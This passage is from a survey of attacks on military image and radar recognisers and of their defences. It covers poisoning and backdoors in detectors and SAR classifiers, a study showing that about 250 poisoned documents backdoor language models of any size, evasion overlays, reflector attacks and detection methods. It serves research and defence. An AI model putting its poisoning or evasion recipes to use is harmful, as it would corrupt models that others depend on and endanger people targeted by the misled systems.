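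If two pictures both get p = 0.95, φ is about 2.94 for each, and the loss test cannot tell them apart. The first might be an easy side view. Models trained with it have an average φ of 3.1, models trained without it 2.9, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then Λ is about 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way. The second might show a rare missile launcher under a net. The average φ is 3.0 for models trained with it and 0.5 for models trained without it, and both standard deviations are 1. Then Λ is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership.

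#### When a positive result is wrong

Even a good test can mislead if members are rare. Suppose an enemy checks 100,000 pictures and 1 percent of them, or 1,000, were in the training set. The test finds 10 percent of the true members (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others (the false-positive rate). It correctly flags 100 pictures and wrongly flags 99 of the 99,000 non-members. The chance that a flagged picture was really in the training set is:

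100/(100 + 99) ≈ 50 percent

The test also misses 900 members, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a candidate is not a member. If the false-positive rate were 1 percent, the test would produce 990 false alarms, and a positive result would be right only about 9 percent of the time. If half of the candidates were members, the original test's positive results would be right about 99 percent of the time.

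Average accuracy does not show these differences. On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, the same attack would be right only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, even though its positive results would be very reliable. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should instead report how many members an attack finds at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent or less. By that measure, most earlier attacks did poorly, and the likelihood-ratio attack was ten times as powerful. Differential privacy can provably limit how well any such test works.

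### What the formulas assume

The evasion formulas assume the attacker can set each pixel exactly. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* considers this far from practical, because most attackers would have to reach the model through a sensor. An army can paint a vehicle, but distance, angle, light and the camera affect how the paint appears in the picture. With ε = 0.1, the best change to the four-pixel picture is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1). If the pattern lands one pixel to the side, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, it becomes (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The score rises from 0.4 to 1.0, so the paint makes the tank easier to recognise. An attacker can instead look for a pattern that lowers the average score over many simulated positions and lighting conditions, though it will usually be weaker in any single view.

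Researchers keep ε small so that the altered picture looks the same to a person, but an army isn't bound by this limit and can repaint a whole vehicle or cover it with a net. Bold changes are more likely to survive distance and poor light than changes of one brightness level, but they are useful only if they don't help human observers find the vehicle.

The extraction formulas assume that the attacker can send any input and get a reliable answer. An enemy that drives vehicles past a drone cannot show it a picture with a single white pixel, and cannot read its reaction reliably. If the reaction gives the wrong impression one time in five, the enemy would have to repeat the same test about 13 times and go by the majority to be 99 percent sure of one label. The forty label-only queries for the four-pixel recogniser would then become more than 500 drives. Capturing a drone that still runs would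 remove these limits.

The likelihood-ratio attack also needs shadow models that resemble the target. According to *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), the attacker trains them using information about the distribution of the data, the model's architecture and the training algorithm. A military developer keeps all three secret if it can. Without this information, the attacker has to guess the two densities, and an error in either can raise the false-positive rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent without the attacker noticing.

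Similarly, a poisoner does not know how many pictures the other side has collected, so it cannot calculate what share of them it planted. But it may control a large part of the supply. If most available pictures of a new vehicle come from parades and exercises that the poisoner stages, it can put the same mark on nearly every example.

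## Experiments on poisoned training data

Even when an attacker controls many of the pictures in a training set, the attack's success depends on what the network learns from them. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, tested this on detectors of military vehicles. They tried both to poison a detector and to find the poisoned pictures. The poisoning worked less well than expected from earlier experiments on everyday photographs.

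### A patch in pictures of military vehicles

Large public collections of military images are scarce, so the TNO group assembled a small one, MilCivVeh, from online sources. It contains 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. Most of the images show vehicles from ground level and fairly large in the frame, unlike images taken from a drone.

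The group adapted an attack from *BadDet* (2022), in which a small patch makes a detector mislabel the objects in a picture. They blended a coloured square into the top left corner of some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". The square was 10 to 50 pixels wide in a picture of 320 by 320 pixels. They then used these images to fine-tune YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, two detectors already trained to recognise everyday objects.

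The attack success rate is the share of patched test samples that the detector wrongly labelled as trucks. The group measured ordinary performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 percent when both are perfect. The ranges below cover nine patch sizes.

| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | F1 on clean images (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
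| YOLOv3 | None | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2 |
| YOLOv10 | None | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5 |

In the original experiments on YOLOv3, poisoning 30 percent of the images gave attack success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 percent on two collections of everyday photographs. The TNO group came close to the lower rate only by poisoning 40 percent, and at that level the detectors did so badly on clean images that an ordinary test would have exposed the problem.

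Even the attacks that succeeded may not have created backdoors, because Liezenga and colleagues noticed that the detectors often mislabelled clean images as trucks at a similar or higher rate than patched ones. If a detector labels 45 percent of tanks as trucks with or without the patch, the patch has no effect. They concluded that the wrong labels in the training data seemed to cause the errors more than the patch did. They also found no consistent relation between patch size and success, so an attacker would have to find good settings by trial and error, presumably without access to the defender's model.

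The group inserted every patch digitally, and they say it is unclear whether a physical patch in a real scene would have the same effect. They call current poisoning attacks on object detectors underdeveloped but still regard poisoning as a threat, partly because developers seldom inspect every image in a large public data set.

### How a network learns a backdoor

In dirty-label poisoning, an attacker who can change labels might, for example, add a patch to a picture of a tank and relabel the picture "truck". Early in training, the network classifies the picture as a tank because everything except the patch resembles other tanks, so its error, measured against the false label, is large.

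The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Linking the patch to "truck" reduces the error on the poisoned pictures and does not affect the clean ones, which contain no patch. Linking tracks and a turret to "truck" would also reduce the error on the poisoned pictures, but would increase it on all the clean pictures of tanks. Over many rounds, the link between the patch and "truck" grows until it outweighs the tank's own features. The model then labels ordinary tanks correctly and patched tanks as trucks.

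This may also explain why heavy poisoning worked badly at TNO. When 40 percent of the pictures have false labels, the clean pictures no longer keep the network from classifying tanks in general as trucks. A good backdoor needs enough poisoned pictures for the network to link the trigger to the false label, but few enough that it still learns the correct labels from the clean pictures.

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker puts the patch on real trucks, which analysts correctly label as trucks. The network can already predict the label from the truck's own features, so the error is small and training does little to teach it the patch. The attacker can compensate by marking many trucks, or by subtly altering the pictures so that the truck's own features are harder to use. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong developed a clean-label attack for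 physical triggers, which are ordinary objects in a real scene. They point out that earlier physical attacks relied on changed labels, and that a person looking at the pictures can notice that the labels don't match.

#### Why results on detectors disagree

*BadDet* tested poisoning attacks with several aims on object detectors, using "person" as the target class. With 10 percent of the images poisoned, a patch 9 pixels wide made the detector report a person who wasn't there more than 95 percent of the time. The attack that made real people disappear succeeded less often, even with 20 percent of the images poisoned and a patch 29 pixels wide. According to the paper, a model can create a false object by memorising the trigger alone, but to hide a real object it has to learn that the trigger cancels the object's features. If this holds for military vehicles, an enemy could make a detector report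 false tanks more easily than it could make the detector miss real ones.

*BadDet+* (2026) compared attacks across several detector designs and found that data poisoning alone was weak. Poisoning more images did not make objects disappear unless the attacker also manipulated the training procedure. Relabelling objects worked only on two designs, DINO and YOLOv5, and only when more than half of the data was poisoned. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) found that physical triggers which work on classifiers had no effect on detectors.

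*CIS-BA* (2025) reports a much easier attack on YOLOv3, one of the detectors that TNO used. The trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The success rate levelled off once more than 0.9 percent of the training images contained it, and the detector still worked normally on other scenes. The poisoned share alone is a poor guide to how hard an attack is. The umbrella is large and touches the person, whereas TNO's patch was in a corner of the picture, often far from any vehicle. This difference in position could explain part of the difference in difficulty, because detectors rely heavily on what is near an object when they label it.

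### Radar and overhead imagery

Backdoors have worked much better on classifiers of radar images. Researchers usually test them on MSTAR, a collection of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images published by the US defence research agency DARPA. It covers ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle.

In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) poisoned MSTAR data in a federated system. Ten sites kept their own images, trained separate copies of a model and sent only their parameter changes to a central server, which averaged them. A compromised site added a trigger, a three-by-three block of bright reflections, to some of its images and gave those images the same false label. It put the trigger in the low-frequency part of each image, where it is hard to see.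 This part consists of the broad variations in brightness and holds most of a radar image's energy.

With plain averaging, the backdoor succeeded 88.5 percent of the time when compromised sites poisoned 10 percent of their images. The success rate rose to 95.7 percent when they poisoned 20 percent and to 97.3 percent when they poisoned 30 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.2 to 85.3 percent over the same range. In a separate test with one compromised site out of ten, the backdoor succeeded 85.2 percent of the time.

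These percentages refer to the compromised sites' own data, so the share of all training images was smaller. The training set had 2,814 images, an average of about 280 per site, so 10 percent of one site's data is about 28 images. But the attacker also controlled the site's labels and training, and its task was easier because each MSTAR image shows one vehicle against a simple background, with no bounding boxes to place. Hou and colleagues inserted the trigger digitally. A metal reflector on a real vehicle can also produce a bright spot, but the spot's position in the image would change with the radar's angle.

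Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, searched for triggers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them. They scored each trigger by its success rate and by how little it changed the image, and they limited how much it could reduce ordinary accuracy. Their attack beat five earlier ones on both scores, on six kinds of network and on both MSTAR and a set of ship images. To repeat the search, an attacker would need radar images and a model similar to the defender's.

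*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) credits Brewer and co-authors with the first backdoor experiments on satellite imagery. They added a white patch to satellite pictures, changed the labels and trained VGG-16, a common classifier, on the mixture. The model gave normal answers unless the patch appeared. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi hid the trigger using a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail. They discarded the trigger's fine detail so that they could blend the rest into an image without a visible change.

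An invisible trigger suits an attacker who can alter files. Dräger and colleagues have such an attacker in mind because developers often save money by using other people's data sets or pre-trained models. But the attacker would also have to alter the images the deployed model receives. Liezenga and colleagues consider this unrealistic for well-protected military systems, so they chose a patch that someone could print and fix to a tank.

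### Share of the data or number of examples

*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) shows that an attack's success can depend sharply on how much of the training data is poisoned. It reports tests on six networks using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. With 0.1 percent of the pictures poisoned, or 50, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.4 to 87 percent depending on the network. With 1 percent, or 500, it was above 91 percent on all six. On VGG19, it rose from 1.6 percent with 200 poisoned pictures to 99.4 percent with 500.

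Because the data set stayed the same size, the share and the number of poisoned pictures rose together, and this experiment can't separate their effects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated them for language models. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others.

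Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

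The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable. They considered a rise of more than 50 after the trigger a clear breakdown, and perplexity rose by more than 200 in the poisoned models.

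The same pattern appeared with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. It also appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on a smaller set of examples, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

#### Two estimates of the risk

If an attack on an image model requires 0.1 percent of the training data to be poisoned, an attacker needs 10 pictures in a collection of 10,000 but 10,000 pictures in a collection of 10 million, which would be hard to plant unnoticed. Developers could then protect the model by collecting more clean data.

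If an attack needs 250 poisoned pictures whatever the size of the collection, adding clean data gives no protection. Those pictures would make up 2.5 percent of a collection of 10,000 and 0.0025 percent of a collection of 10 million. The larger collection may be easier to poison, since it draws on more sources and people check less of it. Souly and colleagues draw this conclusion for language models.

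Most military data sets are small, so the two estimates differ less for them. For example, 250 pictures would be about 9 percent of the MSTAR training set. The estimates differ most for the public collections behind the pre-trained models that many military developers build on. *SSL-OTA* (2024) is the image experiment closest to this case. It poisoned self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures, and then tested the effect on object detection. With 0.1 percent of the pictures poisoned, its better attack succeeded 74.8 percent of the time.

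#### From text to pictures

The figure of 250 doesn't apply to images. In the TNO experiment, poisoning 30 percent of the data, or up to 437 images, did not produce a clear backdoor.

One difference is that a picture gives a classifier one label to learn from, while a document gives a language model a prediction to learn from for every token (a word or part of a word). Each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, so the 250 documents gave the model between 100,000 and 225,000 such predictions. However, developers usually run the same pictures through a network many times, 30 in the TNO experiment, so each poisoned picture counts repeatedly.

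A trigger phrase has the same characters every time, while a painted mark looks different depending on distance, angle and light. The writer of a poisoned document also supplies both the trigger and the response, whereas an enemy that paints its vehicles does not control the labels.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more poisoned examples, and whether the backdoors would survive the further training that developers give a language model before release. Their results also do not show that the number of poisoned pictures needed stays constant as an image collection grows, but they are a reason to repeat the test with pictures before relying on dilution as a defence.

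### Would the red stars work?

The red-star scenario from Starck and colleagues is a case of clean-label poisoning. The attacker could aim to hide tanks that have no star, or to make civilian vehicles with a star look like tanks.

The first condition is that the star is visible to the sensor. Paint barely affects a radar echo, so a SAR recogniser would learn little from it. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, a star one metre wide is about three pixels across, while a seven-metre hull is about 23 pixels long. A low-flying drone would get a much clearer image of the star.

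The network must also rely on the star more than on the tank. The recogniser from the previous section, which assigns a vehicle to the class with the nearest average, illustrates this. Here the first measurement is shape, which is 1 for a tank and 0 for anything else. The second is k if the vehicle has a star and 0 if not, so k is the strength of the star relative to the shape. If every tank in the collection has a star and no other vehicle does, tanks average (1, k) and other vehicles average (0, 0).

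- A tank without a star is (1, 0). Its squared distance is k² from the tank average and 1 from the other, so the recogniser misses it if k is more than 1.
- A bus with a star is (0, k). Its squared distance is 1 from the tank average and k² from the other, so the recogniser calls it a tank if k is more than 1.

If only half of the photographed tanks have stars, tanks average (1, k/2). The recogniser then misses an unmarked tank only if k is more than 2, but it calls a marked bus a tank if k is more than about 1.15. At k = 1.5, it would recognise unmarked tanks but still mistake a marked bus for a tank, and the bus would be fired on. In this small model, incomplete poisoning is therefore less effective at causing misses than at causing false alarms.

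Research on shortcut learning suggests that k could be large. Networks tend to use whatever predicts the label most easily, even if it is unrelated to the object. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cows, which a network may associate with grass because most pictures of cows contain it. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that SAR image recognisers tend to rely too much on the background. A bright, simple star that appears on every tank would be a natural shortcut.

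*Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) is the closest measured case. It used an attribute of the picture as the trigger and left the labels correct. With 60 percent of the target class altered, the model misclassified as the target more than half of the pictures from other classes that had the attribute. An army that paints its own fleet could mark more than 60 percent. The result supports using stars to get civilian vehicles misclassified. It is weaker evidence for hiding unmarked tanks, because the target class made up only 1 to 5 percent of the training data, and overall accuracy would hardly change if the model started missing unmarked members of that class.

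Several things would make this attack harder. A pre-trained network responds to the shapes of vehicles, so it may not rely on the star to recognize a tank. Older photographs, or pictures of the same tank in another country's army, would show the tank without the star. Developers can also paint over the star in their test pictures and see whether the tank's score drops, an easy check once someone suspects the star. The scenario is therefore more plausible as a way to cause false alarms than as a way to hide a tank force.

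### Defences

#### Checking the data

Dirty-label poisoning at the rates TNO used is easy to find by hand. If 20 percent of the images have a false label, an analyst who checks 99 random images will almost certainly find one. At 0.9 percent, the rate in the umbrella experiment, the chance is about 59 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is about 9 percent. With clean-label poisoning, an analyst could look at a poisoned image and see nothing wrong.

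Automatic checks have similar limits. *PiDAn* (2022) flags suspicious training data reliably when more than 10 percent of the samples are poisoned, but may miss the poisoning when only 5 percent are. At that rate the attacks it tested were also weaker, succeeding 65 percent of the time on one set of images and 80 percent on another. Another check, activation clustering, sorts the pictures in a class into two groups by the network's internal responses. In tests on traffic signs in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), its F1 score was 92.5 percent when all poisoned pictures shared one trigger, and 11.1 percent when each had its own.

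Developers can also record the provenance of their data, meaning where each file came from and who has handled it. This helps against someone who alters files in storage. It would not catch the red stars, because the enemy staged the scene and the photographs of it are genuine. Reese and colleagues add that no single organisation can realistically vet all the public data and pre-trained models it uses.

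#### Looking for patches with AutoDetect

The TNO group's own method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds familiar content well and strange patches badly. AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error within each 25-by-25-pixel window and flags the picture if the highest average is unusually high compared with errors on pictures known to be clean.

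The method had an AUROC of 0.941 on MilCivVeh, which is the probability that a random poisoned picture gets a higher error than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. On two sets of everyday photographs, the method scored 0.965 and 0.970. PAD, an existing patch finder, scored 0.902 on MilCivVeh but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the other two sets, where the group tested it on samples because it was so slow.

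AutoDetect needs some clean pictures for comparison, but 99 were enough for MilCivVeh. Its main weakness is small patches, and in tests on everyday photographs it detected patches 10 pixels wide no better than chance. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small can poison a model, yet the most successful attack on YOLOv10 at 30 percent poisoning used that size. They also expect the method to fail on poison without a patch, and a star or an umbrella might look too ordinary to produce a high error.

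False alarms would matter too. AutoDetect was right 95 percent of the time on one of the everyday sets, but half of the test pictures were poisoned. If it were right equally often on both the poisoned and the clean pictures in a collection of 10,000 with 100 poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones. Analysts could still check those 590 by hand much faster than all 10,000.

#### Searching a finished model

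A buyer of a finished model often has no access to its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors without that data. Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

The teams developed two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar clean and poisoned models for reference, but is much less effective on large ones. In trigger inversion, the inspector computes a small pattern for each class that makes the model assign pictures of other things to that class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, the model may contain a backdoor. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it takes far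 more computation than weight analysis.

Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. Trigger inversion can also find patterns that nobody planted, because a network may learn shortcuts that act like triggers. Reese and colleagues call these natural Trojans. An enemy can exploit one just as it could a planted backdoor, so a military buyer has reason to reject the model either way. But the buyer can't tell from this result whether anyone attacked the supplier.

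#### Pruning and further training

Developers who find a backdoor in a network can try to remove it without retraining the network from scratch. In pruning, they run clean images through the network and delete neurons that stay inactive, since some of these may respond only to the trigger. They then fine-tune the network on clean data to restore accuracy lost in pruning. Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg combined the two steps in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) and reported that in some cases the attack success rate fell to zero while accuracy on clean inputs dropped by only 0.4 percent.

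Such results have not provided a general way to remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe removing them completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem, because developers can't be certain that nothing remains. In the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, in a way they could not explain. Retraining from scratch on checked data is safer, but it requires a full training run and depends on someone having found all the poisoned data.

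#### Limiting what each source can do

Developers can also limit how much any single source influences training. In the MSTAR experiment, taking the median of the ten sites' changes instead of the average reduced the backdoor's success from 88.5 to 36.8 percent when compromised sites poisoned 10 percent of their data. Hou and colleagues' defence, which compares the sites' changes for unusual patterns and gives erratic sites less weight, reduced it to 3.2 percent. With this defence, accuracy on clean images was 93.2 percent, slightly higher than with averaging. They designed it with low-frequency triggers in mind and tested it on one such trigger, so it might work less well against a different trigger.

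In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a stricter method, *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which comes with a proof. Developers divide the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, train one model on each part and have the models vote. An added picture goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 50 models vote on a vehicle, with 40 votes for "tank" and 10 for "lorry". Each planted picture can switch at most one vote from "tank" to "lorry", so 14 planted pictures still leave "tank" ahead by at least 26 to 24, and forcing a tie takes at least 15. The developers can therefore guarantee this answer against any 14 added pictures, whatever their content or labels.

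Levine and Feizi could guarantee protection for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against only nine added pictures, though the number was over 500 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, which are much easier to classify. Splitting the 2,814 MSTAR images into 50 parts would also leave each model about 56 to train on, fewer than six per type of vehicle, and it would probably be poor at recognising them. If an enemy paints stars on most of the tanks that the other side photographs, every part of the data will contain poisoned pictures and the guarantee will no longer hold for the vote.

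## Evasion experiments on stored imagery

The simplest way to study evasion is to edit recorded or simulated images. Experimenters can then try thousands of variations with little effort, but they also give the attacker control over every pixel, which an enemy in the field would struggle to get.

### One overlay for many vehicles

The attacks in the mathematics section compute a separate change for each picture, so an attacker would have to repeat the computation for every frame of live video. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO looked for a single faint overlay that would hide any vehicle at any distance. TNO researchers also ran the AutoDetect experiments.

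They used a public video database made for target-recognition research. It shows seven Soviet-type military vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a BMP-2, plus a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove round a circle 100 metres across, so the cameras filmed it from all sides. They used recordings made from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away and trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of three sets: daytime visible light, daytime mid-wave infrared and night-time mid-wave infrared.

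The attacker starts with a random overlay and adjusts it by projected gradient descent to push the model towards the answer "no objects". The attacker applies the same overlay to every frame, so it can't depend on the details of any one.

The group set the limit at 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel because the pattern became easier to see from 9/255 upwards. In a first test on daytime infrared, mAP was 59 percent without an overlay, 39 percent with a limit of 4/255, and 3 percent with 8/255. At 4/255 the detector still found 72 percent of the vehicles, about as many as without the overlay, even though mAP had dropped by a third. At 8/255 it found 4 percent, so the fall in mAP there reflected missed vehicles.

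The group then computed the overlay from recordings at 1,500 metres and tried it at the other seven distances. In a second test, they computed an overlay from the BMP-2 and the SUV and tried it on the other seven vehicles.

| Test | Images | mAP without overlay (%) | mAP with overlay (%) | Average reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven new distances | Infrared, day | 55 | 7 | 89 |
| Seven new vehicles | Infrared, day | 62 | 2 | 97 |
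| Seven new vehicles | Infrared, night | 63 | 8 | 87 |
| Seven new vehicles | Visible light, day | 70 | 19 | 75 |

The paper's abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95 percent for both new distances and new vehicles. The detailed results support this for new vehicles in daytime infrared, where the median is 97 percent, but the median for new distances is about 90 percent. Some of the reductions come from cases where the detector already performed poorly. At 4,500 metres, the overlay reduced mAP from 10 percent to zero, which counts as a 100 percent reduction. The attack was clearly weaker in visible light, where mAP for the BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier fell from 92 to 41 percent.

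Two controls show that the arrangement of the pixels matters. Random noise with the same limit left mAP at 55 percent. When the group shuffled the overlay's pixels, mAP fell only to 46 percent. Both results agree with the earlier calculation, in which the effects of random changes mostly cancel.

The overlays did not transfer well between sensors. The one computed for daytime infrared reduced mAP by 39 percent at night and 29 percent in visible light. The night overlay reduced it by 42 percent on daytime infrared and 18 percent in visible light, and the visible-light overlay by only 7 percent on daytime infrared and 2 percent at night. Each set of images had its own detector, so these tests changed the model's parameters as well as the images, and they give some idea of how well the attack works when the attacker lacks the exact model. All three detectors had the same design and started from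 the same pre-trained parameters, so an attacker with a less similar surrogate would probably do worse.

#### The access it takes

To compute the overlay, an attacker needs the detector's design and parameters. Van Lier and colleagues suggest several ways to get them, including an insider at a partner organisation, theft over a network, and reverse engineering of captured hardware. The overlay covers the whole frame, so an army could not paint it on a tank. The attacker instead has to alter the camera's output before it reaches the detector, perhaps through a corrupted software update or during maintenance. The group thinks such an attack is unlikely to succeed against well-protected systems but would have severe consequences if it did.

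In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that an intruder who can alter images inside a military network could also launch more destructive attacks. But a faint overlay would suit an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed for a long time.

Van Lier and colleagues note that the overlay adds fine grain that camera optics may not normally produce, which could make compressed files larger and show up in a frequency analysis of the image. Operators might also become suspicious if a detector that normally reports people and cars suddenly reported nothing. The overlay would have no effect on software that finds moving objects without a neural network.

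### How much the attacker has to know

The RAND team measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 that labelled 73 percent of clean test images correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of attacker knowledge. When the attacker did not have the network's parameters, the team trained a surrogate model and used it to compute the changes to the images.

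| What the attacker knows | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Parameters, design and training data (white-box) | 8 |
| Design and training data | 10 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| Design only | 15 |
| None of these (black-box) | 18 |

Even the least informed attacker reduced the model's accuracy to only slightly above the 10 percent expected from guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes. An attacker with no inside knowledge could remove 55 of the 65 percentage points of accuracy that the white-box attack removed. When the team blurred the surrogate's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the attack became only slightly weaker, leaving the model's accuracy at 20 percent.

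These figures suggest that keeping a model secret gives little protection, while TNO's tests between sensors suggest it helps a great deal. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. RAND computed a new change for each picture and had to alter only one label, while TNO used one overlay for everything and had to suppress every box around a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that CIFAR-10's pictures are so alike that the surrogate became very similar to the target. An army that trains a surrogate on photographs from its own cameras is closer to the TNO case. The RAND team warns that results will vary from case to case and recommends that the Pentagon repeat the study on models it uses.

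DARPA plans a comparable test on real equipment. According to the *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a red team, which plays the enemy, will receive different amounts of information about the system it attacks so that DARPA can examine the effect of each level of access.

### Attacks on radar images

Radar recognisers are vulnerable to the same methods. *SRAW-Attack* compared nine attacks on eight networks that had each correctly identified at least 96 percent of MSTAR test images. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the gradient-sign method changed the answer on an average of 70 percent of the images the network had got right, and projected gradient descent did so on 73 percent.

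The paper's own attack succeeded 79 percent of the time. It uses nine control points to stretch the picture as if it were printed on a rubber sheet, rather than adding a pattern. The points over the background can move further than the one over the vehicle, which exploits the networks' reliance on the background. According to the paper, this distortion would be hard to produce in a real radar image, but deceptive jamming, in which the enemy transmits false echoes, might be a way to do it.

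#### Simulated reflectors

A corner reflector is a more practical tool. Its three metal plates, set at right angles, send a radar pulse back towards its source, so the reflector appears as a bright spot in the image. Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of reflectors about 30 centimetres wide. They trained a detector to find MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar images and identify their types.

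The detector's mAP was 57 percent on unaltered scenes and 32 percent with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors placed randomly in the scene had no effect. The team then retrained the detector on vehicles with a central reflector, and its mAP on them rose to 56 percent. They add that the reflectors would make the area more conspicuous, since simple software can find bright spots without a neural network.

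The RAND team only briefly tried to optimise where the reflectors went. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) focused on this in *SAIPAS*. They simulated how a reflector's brightness changes with the radar's direction, then used a genetic algorithm to choose positions and angles that would work when the attacker does not know where the radar will be. Their main target was AConvNet, a radar-image classifier that had correctly classified 99.6 percent of clean test images.

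| Reflectors on and around the vehicle | What the attacker knows of the radar's direction | Images misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four, at random positions | Nothing | 7.4 |
| Three, optimised | Nothing | 40.7 |
| Four, optimised | Nothing | 69.1 |
| Eight, optimised | Nothing | 82.2 |
| One, optimised | To within 45 degrees | 47.3 |
| One, optimised | Exactly | Up to 99.2 |

The difference between 7.4 and 69.1 percent shows that the attack depends on the reflectors' position and orientation, and that bright spots alone have little effect. The attack also worked on some networks the attacker had not seen. Reflector positions computed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet, an older general-purpose network, 76.9 percent of the time, but MobileNetV2 was much more resistant.

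This makes RAND's successful retraining less reassuring, because the retrained detector had learned to recognise vehicles with a reflector in one known position, and an attacker with a method like SAIPAS could compute new positions to try against it. The attack would be harder than in the SAIPAS experiment, because that experiment used a classifier on images of single vehicles. Lemeire and colleagues also note that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system.

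### Newer networks

YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and van Lier and colleagues say it is unknown how well their overlay would work on the best current detectors. The radar tests give no reason to expect newer designs to be safer. Two of the eight networks in *SRAW-Attack* were vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The warping attack succeeded on these two 81 and 86 percent of the time, compared with an average of 79 percent across all eight.

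Attackers have also begun to automate the choice of method. *ARMOR++* (2026) used AI agents to combine several kinds of attack on deepfake detectors, which classify pictures as real or generated. The attack still fooled some detectors that the agents could not inspect, including a vision transformer with the defences described below.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can fail in additional ways. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites work that found systematic weaknesses in agents built on such models. Altered images disrupted how the agents matched words to parts of a picture and how they used other software. Neither this result nor the deepfake result measures how well a current model would recognise an altered picture of a tank.

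### Defences

#### Adversarial training

In the notation of the mathematics section, developers who use adversarial training look for the parameters θ that solve:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest J(θ, x + η, y) for any η with no pixel above ε ]

In adversarial training, the inner part of the optimization finds the change η to each training picture x that most increases the error, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed picture. Developers cannot find the exact worst change for a deep network, so they approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. With three steps, each round of training takes about four passes through the network instead of one.

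In *SRAW-Attack*, training one radar network to withstand small changes in brightness reduced the success rate of projected gradient descent from 79 to 48 percent. The warping attack's success rate fell less, from 82 to 63 percent. Warping moves edges, which can greatly change the brightness of some pixels.

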